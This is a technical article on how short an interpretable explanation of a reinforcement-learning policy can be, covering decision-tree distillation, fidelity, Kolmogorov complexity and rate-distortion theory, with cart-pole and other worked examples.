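# Choosing how simple an explanation of an AI policy should be

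## What a policy explanation is and why short ones are inexact

A policy is the rule by which an AI system picks an action in each situation it meets. When the policy is a neural network, the rule consists of thousands or billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read like a written procedure. People who must approve such a system, supervise it or find out why it failed often want a shorter explanation, such as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules. In some situations, the shorter version gives a different action from the one the system would take. A longer explanation removes some of these disagreements but takes longer to read, so choosing a length means deciding how much disagreement to accept.

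Much of the research on policy explanations comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining such systems. Of these, 34 fit a second, readable model to the original, and half of the 34 use decision trees.

### A small example

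A common teaching problem is a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. One version is *Cart Pole*, from Gymnasium, a software library of practice tasks. The state, meaning the information the policy receives at one decision, consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward collected, so a perfect policy earns 500 (or 200 in an older version with a lower step limit).

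A policy for this task turns the four numbers into a push, or into a probability for each push. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a typical network for it, with two layers of 64 artificial neurons. The network has about 4,600 adjustable numbers and uses all of them to compute each push.

They also found a decision tree with four leaves that does nearly as well as possible. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions about the current state. The reader starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each answer down to a leaf, which names an action. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path. In this tree the questions concern which way the pole leans and which way it is turning. Whichever way the pole is turning, the action is generally to push towards the side it leans.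 For example, if it leans left and is turning left, pushing left swings it back to the right. The direction of turning only slightly changes the angle at which the action switches between left and right.

A rule list is a column of if-then lines, and the first line that fits the state determines the action. *LangProp* (2024), which presents a method for having a language model write and improve programs, gives a short one for the cart. This list pushes the cart left if the pole is within 0.1 radians of upright. Otherwise, it pushes right if the pole leans right and left if it doesn't. The list is easy to read, but its average return is only 9.9 out of 500. A comment in the program describes the first line as taking no action, but the code for that action means a push to the left, so the cart moves left from the start until the pole has tipped over.

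### Copying a network into something readable

Vos and Verwer's tree learned the task for itself. A surrogate is a simpler model that someone fits to an existing policy and offers as its explanation, and distillation is the fitting. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, write out the usual procedure:

1. Run the network and record each state it meets, with the action it picks there.
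2. Fit a tree to these pairs, as one would to any labelled examples.
3. Run the tree, record the states it meets, and look up what the network would have done in each.
4. Add these to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat.

The third step is needed because a tree that makes small mistakes drifts into states the network never visits, and the tree has no examples from those states. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, Kohler and colleagues found that stopping after the second step produced students with lower returns.

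The standard score for a surrogate is fidelity, the fraction of test states on which the surrogate and the policy pick the same action. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes this from accuracy, which compares a model with the right answers. A surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats all of the network's mistakes, as it should. Fidelity also depends on the choice of test states. The same tree can score well on states from an ordinary run and badly on states that follow a hard shove.

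Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, distilled a cart-pole network into a list with a single rule. With position *p*, angle *a* and angular speed *w* each rescaled to run from 1 to 2, it reads:

push left if 2.39 ≤ *p*/*a*² + 3.50/*w*² ≤ 5.06, otherwise push right.

The explanation's fidelity was 91.45%, so it did not match the policy in about 855 of 10,000 test states. It also shows that an explanation with few symbols can still be hard to read.

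### Why a shorter exact copy does not exist

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model and make the model redundant. By this argument, a short surrogate must sometimes disagree with the policy it explains.

Let *K* be the number of bits in the shortest exact description of the policy in some fixed language. Any surrogate that can be described in that language in fewer than *K* bits must differ from the policy in at least one state. Otherwise, its description would also be an exact description of the policy in fewer than *K* bits, which contradicts the definition of *K*.

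So the explanation and the policy differ in at least one state. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves this with *K* as the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the policy's behaviour. The theorem includes an added constant, which can cover the length of a program that translates between languages, such as a small one that reads trees.

*K* measures the length of the shortest exact description, not the size of the network. A network that always pushed left would still contain 4,600 numbers, but two words would describe its behavior exactly. (Rudin would call such a network interpretable already.) No general method computes *K*, so there is no general way to work out how short an exact description of a trained network could be.

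Dividing each of the four cart-pole numbers into 32 levels gives 1,048,576 states. A policy is then a table with one left-or-right entry per state, and there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 such tables. There are fewer than 2 to the power 1,001 descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer, so almost every possible policy has no exact description anywhere near that short. Trained networks are far more regular than random tables, which is why surrogates work at all. But the border between a network's "left" states and its "right" states can bend in ways that don't help balance the pole, and an exact description has to reproduce those bends too.

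The same loss occurs when people put a surrogate into words. Dhebar and colleagues explain that when the pole is falling to the left, their rule's condition always holds and the cart goes left. This explanation is shorter than the formula but differs from it in an extreme case. When the angle and angular speed are at the bottom of their scales and the position is at the top, the formula gives 2 + 3.50 = 5.50, which is above 5.06, so the cart goes right.

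For some tasks, such as cart-pole, one can train a different policy that is simple enough to have a short exact description. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that this cannot work for every task. They measure a system's performance by the surprisal of the correct outputs, in bits, which is lower when the system gives those outputs higher probability. Apart from small terms, the surprisal plus the length of a completely faithful explanation must be at least the average complexity of the correct outputs given the inputs. So when a system performs a complex task well, a completely faithful explanation of it has to be long. Suzuki and Wang recommend that AI governance assume explanations will not be completely faithful, and they leave partly faithful explanations, the kind people actually use, to later work.

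### How often they differ, and whether it matters

The argument above shows that the explanation and the policy disagree in at least one state. It does not show whether they disagree in others, and the system might never enter that one state. Rao also derives that the average error must be above zero, but this fails whenever the average leaves out some states, because all the disagreement may be in those. Finding out how often the explanation and the policy disagree requires measurement.

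So is the damage. Dhebar and colleagues ran their surrogates in place of the networks on several tasks, including an underpowered car that must get up a hill and a lunar lander with four actions:

| Task | States where surrogate matches network | Episodes the surrogate completes |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 91.5% | 100% |
| Mountain car | 91.9% | 99.8% |
| Lunar lander, ordinary training data | 81.7% | 48% |
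| Lunar lander, balanced training data | 71.5% | 93% |

On the cart, differing from the network in one state in twelve did not hurt performance. On the lander, the surrogates that matched the network less often landed far more often. Their training data held about equal numbers of examples for each action, which presumably taught them the rare actions that a landing depends on. Dhebar and colleagues conclude that some states are not crucial to the task. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports the same mismatch between fidelity and performance on Atari games. One surrogate with 82.9% fidelity played MsPacman poorly, while another with 54.7% played RoadRunner better than the network it came from.

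A high return does not make that second surrogate a good explanation, because someone who used it to predict the network's next move in RoadRunner would be wrong nearly half the time. Which of the two numbers matters depends on what the reader wants to do.

Even an explanation that agrees with the policy on every action can misrepresent how it works, because two models can reach the same answer from different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race and give the false impression that the model uses it. The remedy is to check the original model. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, did this after distilling a cart-pole policy into a 15-node tree. In the tree, the push depended on the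 cart's position on the track, though there is no physical reason it should. They checked their findings about the tree against the policy, and the two matched. They suspect that the policy had learned to use position as a stand-in for velocity because every training run began near the same spot, and that it may fail if the cart starts elsewhere.

### One decision or the whole policy

That fault would be hard to find by looking at single pushes. Saulières distinguishes explanations of a whole policy, of a particular sequence of events, and of one action in one state. An explanation of one action can be much shorter because it only has to hold near that state, an idea Rao formalizes. But as Bastani and colleagues point out, someone must then check every decision separately.

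*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a popular method for explaining single predictions, warns that an explanation can be faithful near one case without being faithful overall. It adds that an explanation that is faithful overall would also be faithful near each case, which is true of a perfect copy. But a surrogate with 95% fidelity can still be wrong in every state of one small region, and an incident may well happen there.

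A tree serves both purposes to some extent. The whole tree describes the policy, and the path to one leaf explains one action using at most as many questions as the tree's depth.

### Describing the policy or taking its place

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use a readable model instead of a black box, and reports never having met a high-stakes application that needed a black box. Vos and Verwer's results on cart-pole, where the policy must balance a pole, are consistent with this. Trees limited to 16 leaves averaged 493.8, and the better of two kinds of network averaged 492.6. But on a harder version, where the pole starts out hanging down, the best trees of that size averaged 444 and the best networks 599.

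Replacing a policy with its explanation also changes what counts as a fault. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a Master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a pole-balancing network with smoothly varying force into a tree of depth 7. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between fixed levels of force where the network had pushed gently. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know roughly when the network pushes left, but the switching would cause wear in a machine with a motor, so it needs separate tests before the tree is installed in one.

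### The choices to make

Anyone who produces a surrogate as an explanation has five things to settle, each resting on the ones before.

1. **The error measure.** Plain disagreement, disagreement weighted by its cost, and the worst single case can rank the same surrogates differently, as the lunar lander shows.
2. **The length measure.** Leaves, depth and bits are all candidates, and the one-rule formula for the cart is short on some of them and hard to read all the same.
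3. **The curve.** This means fitting surrogates of many sizes and recording the lowest error at each; information theory's rate-distortion function is the ideal form of such a curve.
4. **The point on the curve.** Somebody has to pick one size, by a formal rule or from what the reader needs to decide.
5. **The test.** The chosen surrogate has to hold up on states that played no part in fitting it, and in the hands of the people who will use it.

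## The trade-off as a rate-distortion problem

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with compression when some error is acceptable, as in photographs and recorded music. Claude Shannon founded it in papers of 1948 and 1959. For each level of error, the theory gives the smallest number of bits that any compression method could achieve. A surrogate is also a shorter, imperfect copy of a policy, so the same mathematics can describe how its length limits its fidelity. The match is imperfect because Shannon's results concern long streams of random data, while a policy is a single fixed object.

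### The fewest bits for a given error

The theory starts from a source that emits random symbols *X*. An encoder turns a long sequence of them into a code, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction *Y*. A distortion function sets the penalty for each wrong symbol. For actions, the simplest penalty is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The rate-distortion function, as Krishnamachari (2026) defines it in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, is

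*R*(*D*) = the minimum of *I*(*X*; *Y*) over all ways of producing *Y* from *X* with average distortion at most *D*.

Here *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that *Y* reveals about *X*. The definition takes the minimum because the code must carry every bit that *Y* reveals. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer than *R*(*D*) bits per symbol at distortion *D*, and that codes for long sequences can come arbitrarily close to *R*(*D*). The inverse function, *D*(*R*), gives the lowest average distortion possible with *R* bits per symbol.

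To apply this to a policy, one can write the policy out as a table with one action per state and treat the table as the sequence:

| In rate-distortion theory | In policy explanation |
|---|---|
| Source sequence | The policy's actions, listed state by state |
| Reconstruction | The surrogate's actions in the same states |
| Average distortion | The share of states where they differ (one minus fidelity), or another penalty |
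| Rate | Bits in the explanation, divided by the number of states |
| *R*(*D*) | The best fidelity curve that any kind of explanation could reach |

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely states and two actions, and somebody made the policy by flipping a fair coin for each state. An exact copy takes 1,024 bits. If the surrogate may be wrong in a share *D* of the states, the formula is

*R*(*D*) = 1 − *h*(*D*), where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂ (1 − *D*).

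The function *h* is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability *D*. A reader who knows the surrogate's action in some state is unsure only whether the surrogate is wrong there, which leaves at most *h*(*D*) bits of uncertainty. The explanation has to supply the rest of the information about the policy's action. At 5% error, this is 0.714 bits per state, or roughly 731 bits in all. (Listing the wrong states would take the other 293 bits, an idea used again in the discussion of two-part codes.) At 25% error, the total is about 193 bits.

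Listing the actions for half of the states and guessing "left" in the others gives 25% error, but takes 512 bits. Krishnamachari works through the smallest case, a code with one bit for every two symbols. Keeping the first symbol and guessing the second gives 25% error at half a bit per symbol, and no one-bit code for pairs has a lower error. Reaching 25% error with only 0.189 bits per symbol requires coding many symbols jointly. For the coin-flip policy, the sender and receiver would have to agree on a catalogue of about 2 to the power 193 complete tables, and the sender would then send the number of the closest one. Nobody could read such a number as an explanation, so readable explanations will usually be longer than the lower limit *R*(*D*).

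### The price of an error

Instead of fixing the error and minimising the bits, one can put a price λ on error and minimise the sum:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) + λ × average distortion.

This is the Lagrangian form of the problem. Each value of λ picks out a point on the curve, and λ is the slope there, meaning the number of bits that one more unit of permitted error would save. The standard way to compute the curve is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which works as follows:

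1. Choose λ and guess how often each reconstruction symbol occurs.
2. For each source symbol, weight the reconstructions by those frequencies, and shrink the weight of each one by a factor that depends on λ and on its distortion.
3. Recompute the frequencies from these weights and repeat until they settle.
4. Choose another λ and start again.

For the coin-flip policy, λ = log₂((1 − *D*)/*D*). At 5% error, λ is about 4.25, so permitting one more wrong state shortens the description by about 4.25 bits. The saving falls to 1.58 bits at 25% error and to zero at 50%. Someone who would accept another wrong state only if it saved at least three bits should stop at an error of one in nine, where (1 − *D*)/*D* is 8 and λ is 3.

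Work on explanations often attaches the price to length instead. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) chooses a surrogate by minimising its lack of fidelity on a chosen set of inputs plus λ times a measure of complexity, such as tree depth or the number of rules. A large λ then gives a short explanation, whereas in Shannon's form a large λ gives an accurate one. (The fidelity scores it suggests, such as R², rise as the fit improves, so they need a minus sign before anyone minimises them.)

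*Machine Learning Explainability from an Information-Theoretic Perspective* (Ganguly and Gupta, 2022) also treats choosing an explanation as a rate-distortion problem. Its test, InfoExplain, compares gradient-based methods, which score each input by how strongly the model's output responds to it. The test requires only the inputs, the model and the explanations. It helps users choose among methods but does not determine how long a tree or rule list should be.

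### A single policy instead of a long sequence

Shannon's theorem assumes a very long sequence, but a policy's table has a fixed length. *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (Kostina and Verdú, 2011) shows that the lowest rate for a sequence of *n* symbols is approximately *R*(*D*) plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The term's size depends on how much the source's sequences vary in how hard they are to compress. Sequences of fair coin flips are all equally likely, so the term vanishes and only smaller corrections remain.

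With 1,024 states, an error of 5% allows 51 wrong states, and any one surrogate is within 51 errors of about 2^288 policies. Covering all 2^1,024 policies therefore takes a catalogue of at least about 2^736 surrogates. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that a catalogue *n* times larger is always enough, where *n* is the number of states, which adds 10 bits here. The exact number of bits needed to specify a surrogate is therefore between about 736 and 746, close to Shannon's 731.

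The lack of a source is a more serious problem. *R*(*D*) is an average over everything the source might emit, but someone explaining a policy has one trained network and no distribution of networks that it was drawn from. De Rooij and Vitányi raise this objection about compression in general in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*. They doubt that the objects people compress all come from one distribution, and add that even a real distribution would usually be too large to determine.

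Vereshchagin and Vitányi use a version of the theory that needs no source. For a single object *x*, they define

*r*(δ) = the smallest *C*(*y*) among all *y* whose distortion from *x* is at most δ.

Here *C*(*y*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *y* in bits. If *x* is the policy's table and *y* is the surrogate's, then *r*(δ) is the length of the shortest explanation with error at most δ. At δ = 0, it is the length of the shortest exact description. Suzuki and Wang's theorem about completely faithful explanations covers only this point on the curve. When a well-behaved source does exist, the average of these individual curves comes close to Shannon's curve.

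*C*(*y*) is not computable in general, so de Rooij and Vitányi replaced it with the length of *y* after ordinary compression, and searched for good reconstructions of small images and texts. The compressed length can only overestimate the true complexity, possibly by a lot.

Structure matters a great deal in the single-object version. Suppose the same 1,024 states are numbered from 0 to 1,023, and the policy pushes left below some threshold and right at or above it. Choosing one of 1,024 thresholds takes 10 bits, provided the reader already knows the format. If 5% error is acceptable, the threshold can be off by 51 states in either direction, so ten evenly spaced thresholds cover every case, and choosing among them takes 3.3 bits.

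| Permitted error | Coin-flip policy | One-threshold policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 bits | 10 bits |
| 5% | about 731 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 25% | about 193 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Both policies have the same states and actions, and the size of a network that implements one of them does not show which column applies. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) argues that the complexity of a learned policy is difficult to estimate in advance, and that a policy may need only simple functions over large parts of its state space but more complex ones elsewhere. So in practice, one has to fit surrogates of several sizes to find out.

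### Bits to write and bits per decision

In research on decision-making, "rate" means something other than the length of an explanation, and confusing the two leads to large mistakes. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys this research. Much of the work models a person or machine with limited attention as a channel from the state *S* to the action *A*, and looks for the policy with the highest expected return subject to *I*(*S*; *A*) ≤ *R*. *R* limits how many bits about the current state can influence the action at each decision. The best policy within this limit acts more randomly when *R* is very low and approaches the best unconstrained policy as *R* rises.

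Arumugam and colleagues note that this departs slightly from Shannon's problem. The value of an action depends on what the policy will do later, so changing the policy changes the distortion measure and can also change which states come up. This difficulty arises when someone runs the surrogate in place of the policy, but not when people only read the explanation, because then the original policy still chooses the actions.

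A decision tree's action depends only on which leaf the state reaches, so a tree with *L* leaves needs at most log₂ *L* bits per decision. For 16 leaves, that is at most 4 bits. The figure is lower when some leaves are rare. If 97% of states reach one leaf of a four-leaf tree and 1% reach each of the others, the leaf carries only 0.24 bits on average, although a person studying the tree still has to read all four leaves.

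The coin-flip policy and a one-threshold policy with its threshold in the middle both carry about one bit per decision, since each chooses left or right about equally often. But the coin-flip policy takes 1,024 bits to write down, while the one-threshold policy takes 10. For trees, Rao estimates that the written length grows in proportion to the number of nodes times its logarithm, so doubling the number of leaves more than doubles the length of the explanation, while adding at most one bit per decision.

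Written length is the better guide for someone who has to study the whole explanation before approving a system. Bits per decision matter more in methods that group similar states, such as the information bottleneck. Neither measures the effort of looking up one case.

### Testing Rao's bounds

Rao uses two functions to describe the same trade-off for AI systems in general. The explanation error function ε(*k*) is the lowest error of any explanation whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most *k* bits. The explanation complexity function κ(δ) is the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, in bits, of any explanation whose error is at most δ. When the object being explained is the policy's table, κ is the same function as Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *r*.

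Rao shows that the two functions carry the same information, since ε(*k*) ≤ δ exactly when *k* ≥ κ(δ). If some explanation of at most *k* bits has an error of δ or less, then κ(δ) cannot exceed *k*. The reverse holds because a larger budget still allows every shorter explanation. The proof is sound and is enough to establish Rao's point that a regulator cannot demand an explanation shorter than κ(δ) with an error of at most δ. It gives no numbers, though, and Rao's attempts to supply them are less reliable.

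**Growth with the number of inputs.** Rao considers *L*-Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most *L* times the distance the input moves. This assumption fits a policy that outputs a smoothly varying force better than one that jumps between left and right. Rao divides the range of each of the *d* inputs into *m* equal parts, giving *m*ᵈ cells, and describes the function by its value at the centre of each cell. With inputs between 0 and 1, *L* = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, four inputs require 10,000 cells and nine inputs require about 38 billion.

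This shows that such a length is enough, but not that it is necessary. A policy that always applies the same force is Lipschitz however many inputs it has, and it can be described in a few words. Rao also states a lower bound, that any explanation of *k* bits has a worst-case error of at least some constant times *L*/2^(*k*/*d*). The constant policy contradicts this, since its short description has no error. Even where the bound holds, solving it for *k* gives a length proportional to *d*, not the exponential growth that Rao takes it to confirm.

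A different argument does establish exponential growth for the hardest functions. Suppose each cell in a grid with *m* cells per input contains a small bump, pointing either up or down. If the bumps are taller than the permitted error, no single explanation can be accurate enough for two different patterns of bumps. There are 2 to the power *m*ᵈ patterns, so most of them need about *m*ᵈ bits. With the numbers above, the bumps are tall enough when *m* is 4, which gives 256 bits for four inputs and 262,144 for nine. The number of inputs therefore determines the worst case, but a particular policy may need far fewer bits. Rao also argues that the growth depends on the dimension of the region where the states lie. If a policy has 1,000 inputs but its states stay near a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10.

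Suppose a policy is made by picking one of two actions at random for each of *N* = 2ⁿ states. According to Rao's theorem, for almost every such policy, any explanation of up to about *N* − *n* bits is wrong in at least a quarter of the states. This cannot be right, because one can list the actions for three-quarters of the states and guess the same action for all the rest. That explanation takes 0.75*N* bits plus a short instruction, and it is wrong in only about an eighth of the states.

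The last step of the proof is wrong. Rao first shows that any one explanation has a probability of at most about 2 to the power −0.18*N* of matching a random policy in three-quarters of the states. There are fewer than 2 to the power (*k* + 1) explanations of *k* bits or fewer, so the sum of their probabilities (a union bound) is small only while *k* stays below about 0.18*N*. Rao sets *k* close to *N* and assumes that the small probability of each match outweighs the number of explanations, but that number grows much faster than the probability shrinks. The true threshold is (1 − *h*(0.25))*N*, or about 0.19*N*. For 1,024 states, the proof works up to roughly 185 bits and the true threshold is about 193. Random policies are still hard to explain, but the 25% limit applies only to explanations under a fifth of the table's length, rather than to nearly all explanations shorter than the table.

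**Explanations near one state.** Rao claims that explaining a Lipschitz function within distance *r* of a given input takes only about log(*Lr*/δ) bits. This is reasonable when the neighbourhood is so small that one output value works for all of it. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the area into small regions and describes a program that finds the region containing the input and returns its value. The stated length includes the instructions for finding the region but not the values. In general, the program has to store these values too, and with *d* inputs there are on the order of (*Lr*/δ)ᵈ of them. With four inputs, *L* = 1, *r* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is around 625 values, whereas Rao's formula gives two or three bits.

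For the same number of bits, the best explanation of the policy near one state still has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best explanation of the whole policy. Any improvement comes from having fewer regions to describe, and it can be small if the policy is complicated around the incident.

### Why a measured curve can have dents

Shannon's *R*(*D*) is always convex, so each further unit of permitted error saves fewer bits than the one before. It is convex because a long sequence can mix two codes. Using an accurate code for half of the sequence and a rough one for the other half gives the average of their rates and the average of their errors, so the best curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The coin-flip policy allows this mixing because describing half of its states takes half of the bits. A structured policy may not allow it. For example, describing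 half of a one-threshold policy's states takes either no bits or nearly the full 10, depending on where the threshold lies.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curves of individual objects can take almost any decreasing shape, within limits on how steeply they fall. In one of their examples, raising the permitted error from a sixth to a third saves almost no bits. For a table the size of the cart-pole grid, with its 1,048,576 states, this flat stretch would be at roughly 86,000 bits. An explanation slightly shorter than that would be wrong in at least a third of the states, and one slightly longer could be wrong in only a sixth. (A flat stretch also means that *r* and its inverse are not exact inverses, as de Rooij and Vitányi point out.)

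Rao has a theorem that, for Lipschitz functions, each extra bit beyond some explanation length reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. Rao takes this as support for choosing the simplest acceptable explanation. But the theorem does not specify what that length is. It holds trivially once an explanation is long enough to be exact, because the error is then zero and more bits cannot reduce it. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the shorter explanations that people would actually read.

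Small decision trees can show the same effect. Suppose a policy pushes left when exactly one of two yes-no facts is true, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree with one leaf always gives the same action and is wrong half of the time. Asking about one fact makes two leaves but doesn't reduce the error, because the right action still depends on the other fact. Three leaves reduce the error to 25%, and four eliminate it.

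One way to choose a tree is to minimise its error plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. If the penalty is more than about 16.7 percentage points of error per leaf, the one-leaf tree has the lowest total, and if it is less, the four-leaf tree does. No penalty selects the three-leaf tree, even for a reader who can manage exactly three leaves. To find that tree, one has to limit the number of leaves and minimise the error within that limit.

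The fitting method can also cause dents in a measured curve. Most methods for building trees add one question at a time without checking every possible tree, so they can miss a good tree of one size and find a good one of the next size up. Using a finite sample of test states also adds noise.

### Four trees to choose from

To see how the choice looks with a measured curve, suppose an engineer has distilled one policy into trees of four sizes and compared each tree with the policy on two sets of states. One set contains ordinary states, and the other contains critical states, in which a wrong action, or a wrong prediction of the action, does much more harm than usual.

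| Leaves | Most bits per decision | Disagreement in ordinary states | Disagreement in critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12% | 30% |
| 16 | 4 | 5% | 8% |
| 64 | 6 | 2% | 1% |
| 256 | 8 | 1% | 0.5% |

The smallest tree does much worse in critical states than in ordinary ones, as we would expect if critical states are rare and a small tree can cover only common situations. Trees with 64 or more leaves do better in critical states than in ordinary ones.

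The trade-off is convex in both columns, so each of the four trees is optimal under some penalty on length. The unit of length still matters. Going from 4 to 16 leaves adds two bits per decision, as does going from 64 to 256, but the first step adds 12 leaves and the second adds 192. A penalty per leaf therefore counts much more heavily against the largest tree than a penalty per bit does.

Suppose the engineer decides that each leaf has to reduce the disagreement by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worth reading. The best tree is then the one with the lowest total of disagreement plus 0.1 points per leaf. In ordinary states, this is the 16-leaf tree, at 5 + 1.6 = 6.6 points, against 8.4 for the 64-leaf tree. In critical states, it is the 64-leaf tree, at 1 + 6.4 = 7.4 points, against 9.6 for the 16-leaf tree. With the same threshold, the engineer would therefore choose a tree with four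 times as many leaves if errors in critical states are the ones that matter.

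## Deciding what counts as an error

The engineer in the last example would pick 16 leaves or 64, depending on which states the errors occur in. An error measure consists of a penalty for the surrogate's action in one state and a set of states over which to average the penalties. Below, π(*s*) is the policy's action in state *s* and σ(*s*) is the surrogate's.

### Six measures

Some measures require a value for how much return each action loses. *V*(*s*) is the policy's expected return from state *s* onwards. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. The difference, *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the return lost by departing from the policy once. Suppose a cart has 100 steps left and its pole is about to tip. If the correct push saves the pole, *V* is 100. If the wrong push drops it two steps later, *Q* for that push is 2, so the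 mistake loses 98. When the pole is upright, the policy can correct either push, so the loss is close to zero.

| Measure | Penalty | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action disagreement | 1 if σ(*s*) ≠ π(*s*), otherwise 0 | How often will a reader of the explanation predict the wrong action? |
| Divergence between action probabilities | Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ (*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)), where *p* is the policy's probability for each action and *q* the surrogate's | How wrong will the reader be about the chances of each action? |
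| Distance between continuous actions | (π(*s*) − σ(*s*))² | How far off is the predicted force or speed? |
| Loss of value | *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, σ(*s*)) | What would the surrogate's action cost here? |
| Difference in return | The policy's average return minus the surrogate's, from running both | How well would the surrogate do in the policy's place? |
| Worst case | The largest penalty in a set of states | How bad can the explanation be anywhere in the set? |

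Unlike plain disagreement, **divergence** distinguishes near-ties from firm decisions. If the policy pushes left 51% of the time and the surrogate 49%, their most likely actions differ, but the divergence is only 0.001 bits. If the policy pushes left 99% of the time and the surrogate 51%, their most likely actions agree, but the divergence is 0.89 bits. A rule that names a single action has infinite divergence from a policy that sometimes does something else, so the surrogate has to give probabilities too.

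Divergence also limits the difference in return. *Critical-State RL* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools, relies on a bound of √2 × *R* × √*D*. Every return lies between −*R* and *R*, and *D* is the divergence summed over a run, using natural logarithms. With *R* = 1 and *D* = 0.02, the two returns can differ by at most 0.2.

**Distance** suits actions that lie on a scale. Al-Tamari and Kadour reported squared error and correlation for their pole-balancing tree alongside its success rate. The tree could only choose among fixed levels of force, so its squared error could not reach zero. An average of squared errors also does not show where the errors are. An error of 0.1 in every state gives the same average as an error of 1 in 1% of states and none elsewhere. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) distilled nine control policies into rules and found that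 a lower squared error did not always bring a higher return, because small deviations compound over a run.

When action numbers are only labels, the distance between them doesn't measure how wrong a choice is. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted a straight-line formula to the action's number and rounded the result. In lunar lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. A result midway between left and right therefore fires the main engine, and these surrogates crashed the lander.

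**The worst case** is only useful with a graded penalty, because with plain disagreement every inexact surrogate scores 1. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies one for descriptions that group states together. The penalty is the largest difference in *Q*, for any action, between two states in the same group. If one leaf of a tree covers a state where braking has a *Q* value of 10 and another where it has a value of 2, the leaf's error is at least 8, however rarely either state occurs.

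Ordinary test runs can miss the worst case. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for distilling networks into decision trees. One of these trees played a simplified game of Pong perfectly. The researchers then used a solver to check every permitted starting position, and it found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle wavers and may miss the ball, although the original network did not fail there.

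How much an error matters depends on the use. *DreamTest* (2026) looks for an agent's failures inside a learned simulation. It separately scores the simulated actions, the path through the states, and the moment the episode ends. After 30 steps, the simulated paths were off by about half a standard deviation, which was good enough because the simulation only had to rank risky starting conditions above safe ones.

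### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama use a small decision problem to prove that ranking two surrogates by plain disagreement can put the worse one first. With numbers filled in, their problem is a row of 199 squares, numbered −99 to 99. The system starts on square 0 and has 300 steps. On square −98 it can step down to collect a reward of 300, and reaching square 99 gives a reward of 299.5. Collecting either reward ends the run, and walking off the left end gives no reward.

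The best policy is to walk left to square −98 and step down. This holds even to the right of the start, where there is still time to walk back, except on square 99, where it is too late to turn and the policy is to go right. Suppose the only two explanations short enough to use are "always go left" and "always go right".

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the policy | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
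| Total loss of value | 300 | 0.5 |
| Return (the policy earns 300) | 0 | 299.5 |

"Always left" is wrong on one square, −98, where moving left goes past the prize. "Always right" contradicts the policy on 99 squares. On 98 of them, moving right loses nothing because the policy could still turn back and collect the prize, so *V* and *Q* are both 300. Only the step from 98 to 99 lowers the value, from 300 to 299.5.

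Theorem 2.3 in the paper states the result for a run of any length *T*. As *T* grows, the disagreement of "always left" shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, while its loss of value per step does not shrink. The reverse is true for "always right".

Neither "always left" nor "always right" is a good explanation of the policy. A reader given "always left" would predict 99 steps out of 100 correctly but never learn that the policy collects a prize. With "always right", the reader would expect the system to walk the wrong way. "Always right" has the lower loss of value because that measure scores how well a surrogate would do in the policy's place.

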